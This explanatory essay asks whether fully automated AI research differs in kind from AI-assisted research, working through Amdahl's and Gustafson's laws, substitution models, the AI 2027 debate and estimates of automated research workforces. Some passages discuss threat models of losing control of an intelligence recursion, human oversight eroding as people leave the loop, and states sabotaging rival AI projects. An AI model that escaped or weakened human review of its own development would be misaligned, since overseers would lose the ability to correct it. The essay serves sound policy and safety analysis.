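# Why fully automated AI research is treated as different in kind from AI-assisted research

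## AI-assisted research, fully automated research and the claim that they differ in kind

AI research is the work of making better AI systems: choosing questions, designing and running experiments, writing code, training models, testing them and judging the results. Until recently, people did all of this themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. People at those companies still choose what to work on and decide which results to believe, so the research is AI-assisted. In fully automated research, AI systems would do every task without waiting for a person. No company has reached that point, though the leading ones are trying to automate the work.

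Some strategists and researchers hold that fully automated research would differ in kind from AI-assisted research, and that governments should treat its arrival as the more dangerous event. They argue that people are the slowest step in research and limit its pace as long as any essential task needs them. Even if AI already did nine tenths of the work, automating the last tenth could therefore make progress much faster.

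### The tasks of AI research, and one small project

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, lists the tasks involved in AI R&D in detail. Epoch AI modelled the list on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, but O\*NET's entries were too vague to use. The first task it gives for computer research scientists is to analyse problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six stages, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, with some as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they start.

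According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), before a new idea improves one of the company's main models, researchers have to design the improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge what worked into the core training run. A failure at any of these stages can hold up the rest.

A small project shows which steps of research an AI tool speeds up and which it doesn't. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then working independently, set an AI coding agent to improve the training of a small language model. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions such as editing files and running programs.) Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. Karpathy then applied these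 changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster.

| Stage | What it covers | Who did it in Karpathy's project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Karpathy, who set the goal, the limits and the measure of success |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The agent, which came up with each change to try |
| Build | Code and datasets | Karpathy built the system; the agent rewrote the training code |
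| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware | The agent |
| Analyse | Experiments and models | The agent scored each run; Karpathy tested the changes on a larger model |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | The agent reported to Karpathy, who told the public |

The agent ran 700 experiments in two days, about one every four minutes, which is faster than any person works. It needed no human help while the experiments ran. But people still had to write the text file specifying its goal, what it should leave alone and when it should stop. Afterwards, they had to decide whether 20 tweaks to a toy model were worth trying on a bigger one, and what to ask next. A faster agent would shorten the two days but not the time spent waiting for people to do this work.

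The project is a long way from an AI system that improves itself. The agent was adjusting a different and much simpler model, whose whole training program was 630 lines of code. A frontier laboratory's is orders of magnitude larger. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that experiments of this sort have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Karpathy expects every frontier laboratory to do the same at scale, with swarms of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones, while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges". Much of the dispute is about whether human contributions would be optional.

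In a more ambitious project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. The agents proposed the ideas and ran the experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the results as a share of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing. The method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but this work covered only the first stage on Epoch AI's list and part of the fifth.

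Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. The step from 4 to 5 matters most for the argument about full automation, because at 4 the work still stops until somebody approves it. However, not every task that people do now will need to reach 5. Epoch AI points out that AI systems doing research might never have to write a memo summarising their findings if they have some other way of passing results to one another.

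### What an intelligence recursion is

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon outstrip people, and in the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. The version of this idea that matters for present-day strategy comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI.

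"Superintelligence Strategy" defines an "intelligence recursion" as fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from the AI-assisted kind that laboratories do now. The older phrase, "recursive self-improvement", suggests a single program rewriting itself, though laboratories now use it for everything from any AI contribution at all to full autonomy. In an intelligence recursion, a population of AI systems designs the next generation with no person in the process. By this standard, neither Karpathy's project nor the one by Wen and colleagues comes close to qualifying, however little the people involved had to do.

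Hendrycks and colleagues start their illustration with one AI system that does world-class AI research at about 100 times the pace of a human. Running 10,000 copies of it without pause would provide the labour of a million researchers. Progress plainly would not go a million times faster, and they do not infer that it would, because the copies would duplicate one another's work, share a limited stock of chips and have to wait for experiments to finish. They use a far more modest figure, writing that even if the recursion sped research up only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

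They assume the tenfold speedup without deriving it, and the gap between a million and ten is meant to make the assumption look safe. Whether it is safe depends on how much of the extra labour is wasted, which this example cannot settle. The example does show how much even a tenfold speedup would matter. According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems in 2023 could complete research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and by September 2026 they could complete tasks that take hours or days. At ten times the pace, the same three years of progress would take about four months.

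A recursion is a way of doing research, and an intelligence explosion is one possible result. Hendrycks and colleagues think an explosion could follow if the rounds of improvement come fast enough and do not quickly level off. Chan and colleagues define an explosion by its outcome, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A recursion that stalled after a year would not be an explosion, but it might still put one country well ahead of the others, which may be bad enough for a rival.

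### Why a rival would be alarmed

Hendrycks and colleagues, writing about deterrence, argue that a state that automates AI research threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the process. If it loses control, which they consider likely when the recursion runs at full speed, the resulting systems endanger everybody. If it keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly, with AI so far ahead and weapons or defences so much better that even a nuclear-armed rival is at its mercy. A rival government would therefore have reason to want the project stopped even without knowing which outcome to expect.

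They derive the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) from this, named to echo the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. States would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt. The means range from espionage and covert tampering with a training run to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and, at the extreme, missile strikes, which they think would probably be unnecessary. They believe the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and very hard to protect.

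Rivals already tolerate one another's chatbots and AI-assisted laboratories, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that merely run services for consumers. They therefore need a kind of project different enough from ordinary AI work to justify sabotage, and their leading candidate is the intelligence recursion, in which AI research is fully automated. If fully automated research were only somewhat faster than what came just before it, threatening to attack it while tolerating its predecessor would make little sense, so much of their strategy depends on the two differing in kind.

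### The three parts of the claim

"Different in kind" can mean several things, and people who use the phrase often run them together. The claim comes apart into three:

1. A ceiling on the speed of research disappears.
2. Research labour begins to grow with AI progress itself.
3. Human thought and review no longer set the pace.

However fast AI does its share of the work, the tasks people still do limit how fast research as a whole can go, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit. As its engineers pushed more AI-written code through the company, human code review became a new bottleneck, and employees working with AI now produce more ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort. Once no task needs a person, this limit disappears. In Anthropic's account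 of a fully automated laboratory, the pace then depends on the available computing power and how quickly AI systems find more efficient ways to use it.

Full automation also changes how research labour grows after the first jump in speed. A laboratory staffed by people must hire from a scarce supply of good researchers, whereas one staffed by AI systems can enlarge its workforce through its own research. If the AI researchers find a way to run their successors on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues describe this as a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. They calculate that, at full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow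 that much.

Loops of this kind are not new. Engineers have long designed better chips with tools that run on earlier chips, and no explosion followed. Chan and colleagues answer that the difference may lie in how large a part AI plays in producing its successor. That is reasonable, but it makes the difference one of degree, since AI's part grows with every task it takes over. Epoch AI notes that, on some definitions, an intelligence explosion could begin well before the last task is automated. Of the three parts, this one gives the least support to a sharp line at 100% automation.

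The part about human thought and review concerns control more than speed. People who do some of the research can see what is going on, and the work stops if they stop. At ten times the present pace, a committee that met monthly would face ten months' worth of today's progress at every meeting. Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in the research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. Even if AI systems could do every research task as well and as cheaply as people, a company could still require a person to approve each training run, deliberately keeping a limit on the pace of research. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such restraint would survive competition between states, and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

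Each part of the claim could be true without the others. For example, a laboratory that removed its people would also remove the ceiling and human review. But it might get one large increase in speed and then accelerate no further, because its growing workforce would run short of computing power.

### Who holds the claim and who doubts it

People inside the companies concerned also take some version of the claim seriously, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do. Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion a "qualitative shift" but describe the evidence as preliminary. Their paper's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, also a co-author, made the case for a sudden change by arguing that perhaps a few dozen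 top researchers produce the biggest advances today and that automation could replace them with millions of copies. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press, in the story that Fortune republished, that building fully autonomous AI research is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

The doubters give different reasons. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, told Transformer that automating research alone would not drive enormous progress, because computing power would still be scarce. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the need for real-world data to severely limit the speed of progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of machine reasoning, among the critics who expect diminishing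 returns or other basic constraints to prevent runaway progress. Thickstun points out that AI models have helped build their successors for years, so a kind of recursive self-improvement is already under way. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls the companies' talk of recursive self-improvement a "hype train".

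## How to calculate the most that a partial speedup can achieve

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours from the first idea to a trusted result, with each step waiting for the one before. People spend 80 of those hours on work that an AI system could do 100 times faster, and the other 20 on work that no AI system can do yet. If the AI system takes over its part, the 80 hours shrink to 48 minutes and the whole project takes 20.8 hours, which is 4.8 times as fast. If the AI system were a million times faster than people, the project would still take slightly more than 20 hours.

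The same sum works for any project. Let p be the share of the original time that AI accelerates, and s the number of times faster that share becomes. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the part that people still do, plus p/s for the part that AI has accelerated. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up tasks that take a fraction p of the total research time by a factor of s, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the overall speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). For example, if people still do the tasks that took a fifth of the original time, at the same pace as before, the ceiling is a fivefold speedup.

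The argument comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, was answering colleagues who thought that single processors had reached their limits and that progress would come from linking many of them. He pointed out that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "data management housekeeping", which apparently had to run in sequence however many processors were available. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit such a machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one. His paper has no equations, and others later put the rule into the form above.

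*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to work that people share with AI agents. The agents correspond to the processors and split the routine subtasks among themselves. The novel part of the job, which needs human thought, corresponds to Amdahl's housekeeping.

### What the last 5% is worth

The table shows what happens to the 100-hour project as AI takes over more of it, always working 100 times faster than people.

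| Share of original time that AI accelerates | Hours the project now takes | Speedup | Ceiling, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 20.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 5.95 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 1.99 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 1 | 100 | none |

In a 100-hour project where automated work runs 100 times faster, automating the first half saves 49.5 hours and roughly doubles the speed of research. Automating the last 5% saves less than five hours but makes research about six times faster, because by then the project takes just under six hours, five of which are human work. This arithmetic is central to the claim that full automation differs in kind from AI assistance. On this calculation, a laboratory that has automated 95% of its work still has most of the speedup ahead of it.

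The gain from automating the last part of the work depends on how fast the AI is. If AI works s times faster than people, moving from automating a share p of the work to automating all of it multiplies the speed of research by s(1 − p) + p. Automating the last 5% therefore makes research about 1.5 times faster if AI is ten times faster than people, and 51 times faster if AI is 1,000 times faster. Until all the work is automated, faster AI brings little. With 90% automated, increasing AI's speed from 100 to 1,000 times that of people raises the overall speedup only from 9.2 to 9.9. With everything automated, the same increase makes research ten times faster.

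The table also shows AI as a hundred times faster than people on every task, which is generous because the last tasks to be automated will presumably be the ones AI does worst. If AI did the final 5% only twice as fast as people, the project would take 3.45 hours, a speedup of 29. That is 1.7 times the speedup at 95% automation, which is useful but hardly a change in kind.

### Where the formula goes wrong in use

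In the formula, p is a share of time, but it is easy to enter the share of code that AI writes, which companies often publish. Suppose that writing code takes a quarter of a laboratory's working hours and that AI writes 90% of the code, 100 times faster than people would. Then p is 22.5% and research goes about 1.3 times as fast. Entering 90% instead would give a speedup of 9.2 times. Averaging speedups across tasks also gives the wrong answer. If half the work goes 100 times faster and the other half no faster, the average speedup is about 50, but the whole project goes only twice as fast.

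Even an accurate timesheet may not show what share of the work must stay human. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that the published estimates of this share come from studies of how people spend their time now, not from measurements of the minimum the work requires. A researcher who spends ten hours a week discussing results might manage with two if everything else went faster. The difference matters because the ceiling on the speedup is 10 if a tenth of the work has to stay human, and 50 if only a fiftieth does.

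People also move to other work when AI takes over their tasks. Suppose a team of ten has five people writing code and five designing and interpreting experiments, all at full capacity. If AI takes over the coding and the coders leave, the other five get through no more experiments than before, so research does not speed up. If the coders switch to experiments, the team can design and interpret twice as many, which is the speedup of two that Amdahl's formula gives. The formula, applied to hours of labour, therefore assumes that everybody moves to whatever work is left. That may be optimistic, because a good programmer may have poor judgement about experiments. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also cites Fred Brooks's work on software projects, in which adding people to a late project increases the time they spend communicating.

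A more basic objection is that people with faster tools seldom keep doing the same job. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, described three programs at Sandia National Laboratories that simulated stress in beams, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. Their sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, so Amdahl's formula limits their speedup to roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors. Sandia reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by running bigger problems, not by running the old ones faster. Scientists who get more processors choose a finer grid or more time steps, and the run takes about as long as before. The parallel work therefore grows with the number of processors, while the sequential work hardly grows.

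Gustafson therefore kept the running time fixed and let the problem grow. If s′ is the sequential share of the time on the parallel machine and p′ the parallel share, then N processors do s′ + p′N times as much work as one processor would do in that time. Take a laboratory where people's tasks fill 5% of the week and AI systems, working 100 times faster than people, fill the rest. It does about 95 times as much work as people alone would, compared with a speedup of 16.8 in the table. (The 5% here is a share of the new week, whereas in the table it is a share of the old one.)

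How much this helps the case for partial automation depends on how useful the extra work is. It was very useful to Sandia's scientists, who wanted bigger simulations. A laboratory trying to reach a particular level of AI capability sooner is closer to Amdahl's case, because running ninety more variants of a routine experiment may not get it there much faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes the same distinction, describing Gustafson's kind of gain as "exploitation scaling, not exploration scaling". A rival government worried about which laboratory reaches that level first should probably start from Amdahl's figure and add something for the extra experiments.

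AI could also reduce the number of experiments that a laboratory needs. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, imagine an AI system that is superb at choosing experiments but poor at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time and goes no faster, Amdahl's formula, which assumes a fixed set of steps, caps the speedup at two. But if each experiment the system chooses yields three times as much information as one a person would have chosen, the laboratory needs only a third as many. Carrying them out then takes a sixth of the original total time, and the speedup could reach six.

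In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland calls this skill research taste and treats it as a multiplier, so that five times better taste yields five times as much from the same computing power. Some evidence suggests that people differ a lot in it. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best rather than its median employee. The median answer was about six times, with about three times coming from the choice of experiments alone. They received only eight replies, all guesses, so the figures are suggestive at most.

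### When one task can make up for another

Amdahl's formula assumes that every task is indispensable and that doing more of one never makes up for doing less of another. In real research, some tasks can partly replace others. In Karpathy's project, for example, hundreds of cheap trials partly replaced careful thought about which to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a user who wants the most output for the money will raise the ratio of the first to the second by σ%. When σ is zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more easily one input can replace the other.

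Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model of AI research on this idea, using what economists call a constant-elasticity production function. Research consists of a continuum of tasks, and r(i) is the amount of work done on task i. Total research output R is a kind of average over all the tasks:

R = (average of r(i)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is close to zero, this average is close to its smallest member, so the most neglected task determines the overall pace. When σ is 1, it is the geometric mean. As σ becomes very large, it approaches the ordinary average, and enough work on one task can fully make up for neglect of another.

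Tadepalli takes σ to lie between zero and one, which makes tasks complements. Doing more of one task helps, but by less and less unless the others also increase. Tadepalli rejects the usual scalar model of research, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. On that model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

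Now let AI do a share α of the tasks while L human researchers spread themselves over the rest. Each remaining task gets L/(1 − α) of human work. If AI labour is unlimited, the automated tasks drop out of the average, and the most that the laboratory can produce is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is zero, the exponent is −1 and the expression becomes L/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's ceiling. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 in calibrating the model, which makes the exponent about −2.6. At 95% automation, this raises the ceiling from 20 to about 2,200 times what people alone could do.

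No laboratory has unlimited AI labour, so a finite case is more informative. The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to a laboratory whose AI systems supply 100 times as much labour as its people. It shows the laboratory's research capacity as a multiple of what the people could do alone.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | σ = 0 (Amdahl's case) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
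| 80% | 5 | 10 | 33 |
| 90% | 10 | 26 | 68 |
| 95% | 20 | 63 | 91 |
| 99% | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 100% | 101 | 101 | 101 |

(At 95% the first column gives 20 where the earlier table gave 16.8, because people and AI systems here work at the same time instead of taking turns.)

If no task can replace another, automating the last 5% multiplies research capacity by five. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, it adds about 60%, and with σ = 0.61, about 10%. At σ = 0.61, most of the gain comes between 50% and 90% automation, so a government that waited for the last task to be automated would have missed it. The sharp jump at the end of Amdahl's table therefore depends on tasks being close to irreplaceable, as Amdahl's formula assumes.

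The jump returns, however, when AI labour is abundant enough. With 1,000 times the labour of the human staff and σ at 0.61, automating the last 5% of the work roughly doubles research capacity. With a million times the labour, it multiplies capacity nearly 500-fold, because the laboratory is by then close to the most it can achieve with 95% automation. Progress would rise by less than these figures for research effort, since Tadepalli also allows for researchers duplicating one another's work.

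Using a single σ for all research is also a simplification. Extra experiments can make up for mediocre judgement about which to run, but no number of them can replace a signature that company rules require. One such task is enough to bring back Amdahl's ceiling, however easily the other tasks substitute for one another.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought this argument to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the essay *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he accepted the economists' point that after automating 70% of a job "quickly the remaining 30% become your bottleneck". He thought anything short of full automation would leave human researchers as a major bottleneck and speed up progress relatively little. He also expected the last 10% of a researcher's job to be especially hard to automate.

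He parted from the economists over how long this would matter. Automating 80% of the work people did in 1800 caused no growth explosion, because everybody moved to the other 20%. But that was a whole economy, with haircuts in it. AI research is a small part of the economy that people can do entirely on a computer, so Aschenbrenner saw no reason why AI could not take over all of it. He guessed that the hard remainder would delay things by a couple of years, in three steps:

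- In 2026 or 2027, AI systems that nearly replace engineers would make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast.
- In 2027 or 2028, systems that automate more than 90% of research would make it at least three times as fast.
- In 2028 or 2029, full automation would make it at least ten times as fast.

The middle figure, a threefold speedup at 90% automation, is well below the tenfold maximum given by Amdahl's formula. It would mean that AI did its share of the work only about four times faster than people. Aschenbrenner allowed for difficulty in coordinating a giant organisation of automated researchers, which may explain part of the gap. His tenfold figure for full automation is also a judgement, which he reached by reducing a millionfold increase in research effort to account for shortages of computing power and other obstacles. His forecast fits the pattern expected from Amdahl's law, with modest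 gains before a larger one, but he did not calculate it from the law.

### Does AI 2027 bet against Amdahl's law?

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research and reaches superintelligence within a year. *Takeoff Forecast* gives the estimates behind that timeline, which depend on three milestones in AI research.

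| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speedup of software research | Median time to the next milestone for people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, at the level of the best engineer but 30 times faster, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 5 | About 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | 25 | 19 years |
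| Superintelligent AI researcher | The same job, exceeding the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 | 95 years, to superintelligence |

People working alone would need more than a century to cover this distance. With the speedups, the median forecast is about one year.

Only the first milestone is a partial speedup, and Kokotajlo and Lifland reason about it much as Amdahl did. They estimate that coding would go about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's formula, faster coding alone would make research five times faster only if coding took 81% of research time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach their fivefold estimate by assuming that the laboratory would change how it works. It could give all its computing power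 to the most urgent project for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times), waste fewer of them on bugs (1.2 to 2 times) and test more in each one (1.1 to 1.5 times). After a small deduction because identical copies of the AI would share the same blind spots, the product is 5.8, which they round down to 5 and call a guess.

The figure of 25 for full automation is also rough. Multiplying a similar list of factors gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. Two other methods, both based on small surveys, gave 26 and 24. They got 250 by multiplying 25 by ten, because they judged that the extra skill would be worth two more steps, each as large as the threefold gap in research taste between median and top employees.

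*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong that April, argued that speedups of this size are possible only if nearly every detail of research gets faster. Developing a model takes many kinds of work, and some will be harder to automate than others. The essay noted that Amdahl's law often starts to limit gains when engineers try to make a system merely twice as fast, and called a projection of 2,000 times "pricing to perfection". It questioned whether better experiments would make up for slow tasks, because choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

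In the discussion that followed, the critic illustrated the objection with a numerical example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is no real help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so AI can make research at most 100 times faster.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the definitions rule this case out. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, including any bottleneck tasks. Even if it were barely better than people at the ten bottleneck activities, it would still do them 30 times faster, which raises the critic's limit from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt thought a serious objection would have to rest on shortages of computing power. He also thought the scenario's speedups were too high, but that its estimates of how long people would need on their own were somewhat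 too long.

In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic largely conceded, withdrawing the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone had been reached. But the critic now expected the milestones to take longer to reach. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at every odd job in a laboratory, it is harder to build than the name suggests, and people have to build it without its help. Both sides had accepted Amdahl's arithmetic all along and had disagreed about which tasks the milestones covered.

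The critic still found the largest speedups hard to believe, even with every task automated. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives an example in which research could go 2,500 times faster if AI systems chose experiments ten times better, learned five times as much from each, avoided bugs that would have wasted half of them and used a twenty-fifth of the computing power for each. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, and a speedup that large would require all four.

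A common reply is to imagine the reverse. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asks readers to picture a laboratory with the usual computing power but far fewer researchers, who also have far less time to think. It argues that anyone who expects this laboratory to fall well behind should expect one with many fast researchers to pull well ahead. But when inputs are complements, dividing one by some factor slows the work more than multiplying it by the same factor speeds the work up. In an informal poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, six AI safety researchers gave a median guess that ten times the computing power would make their work 1.18 times as fast, while a tenth of it would cut their speed to 0.6 times its current level. The same asymmetry could easily hold for labour.

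The scenario's forecasters have since lowered their estimates of what partial automation can do. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts their median date for a superhuman coder three to five years later than before. They attribute about two years of that delay to AI speeding up research less before that milestone than they had previously estimated. The old model did not properly account for ideas becoming harder to find, and it overestimated the speedup from AI systems that precede the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug.

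Speaking from memory on AXRP in August 2026, Lifland said that in the newer model even unlimited coding labour would make research only perhaps 15 times as fast, if computing power and research taste stayed the same. Amdahl's formula gives the same limit for a laboratory where about 7% of the work still goes at the old speed.

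## How to calculate what changes when no task needs a person

Full automation lifts the limit set by Amdahl's law and also lets a laboratory enlarge its workforce through its own research. Lermen regards this as a difference in kind in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026). Lermen writes that computing power has long grown exponentially, "but human researchers do not become smarter or faster".

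A company can hire more people quickly for a while. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a growth rate for OpenAI's staff that amounts to about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. But to keep growing at that rate, a company of 4,000 would need 400,000 people in about five and a half years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research of any kind, most of them far from the frontier.

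An automated workforce has no such limit on recruitment. Chan and colleagues base their figure of hundredfold growth within months or years on evidence that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware. If it had all come from better software, hundredfold growth would take about eight months at the fastest rate and two years at the slowest.

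### The size of the automated workforce

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chan and colleagues estimate the workforce by dividing the number of tokens that a company can generate in a day by the number that make up one researcher's working day. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate roughly 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The division is then

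10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. The true number of tokens in a researcher's day could easily be ten times higher or lower, so they give a range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), whose answer depends heavily on how a day's work is measured. Epoch AI put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so that output would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Comparing OpenAI's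 chips with the estimated computing power of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers.

All these figures assume that AI researchers that don't exist yet would run on today's chips. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. That may well be wrong at first, because models often do better when they use more computation on each problem, and the first to match human experts could be very expensive to run. Forethought considers a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, so the laboratory would gain hardly any labour even though it had automated every task.

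Such a handicap would probably not last. If running costs kept falling at the rates above, a thousandfold disadvantage would disappear in one to three years. Still, a company might not have millions of AI researchers until some time after AI can do every research task. The estimate of 20 million also assumes that all the computing power OpenAI uses to run models would go to research, though much of it presumably serves customers.

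### How research can speed itself up

Progress may not accelerate even as the workforce grows, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Forethought illustrates these two opposing effects with a toy laboratory that has a fixed set of chips and one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to halve the computing power needed to run the researcher, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

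Suppose one researcher writes one paper a month, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each takes three quarters as long as the one before, so calculated efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling instead requires three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. The pace stays constant if each doubling requires twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has also doubled.

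Chan and colleagues put the same contest into an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which quality improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, so that doubling E multiplies the speed by 2^λ. Economists normally take λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The equation leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

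Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or the proportion by which software improves in a given time:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If β is above zero and the human workforce is fixed, each improvement increases the bottom of the fraction but not the top, so the growth rate falls. A laboratory staffed by people can keep its growth rate steady only by adding researchers fast enough for E^λ to grow as fast as A^β.

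Full automation ties E to A. If A measures how cheaply AI systems run, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and makes the next one come sooner. Chan and colleagues write the condition as r = λ/β > 1, where r is the returns to research effort. It is the number of times that software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. (Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

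In this equation, automation changes the exponent on A from −β to λ − β. This counts as a difference in kind only if the new exponent is positive. If r is below 1, progress still slows down, but more gently than with a fixed human staff. If people still do even one task that nothing can replace, that task limits E, and once E reaches the limit, the fixed-workforce case applies again. If tasks can partly replace one another, some of the feedback could start before every task is automated.

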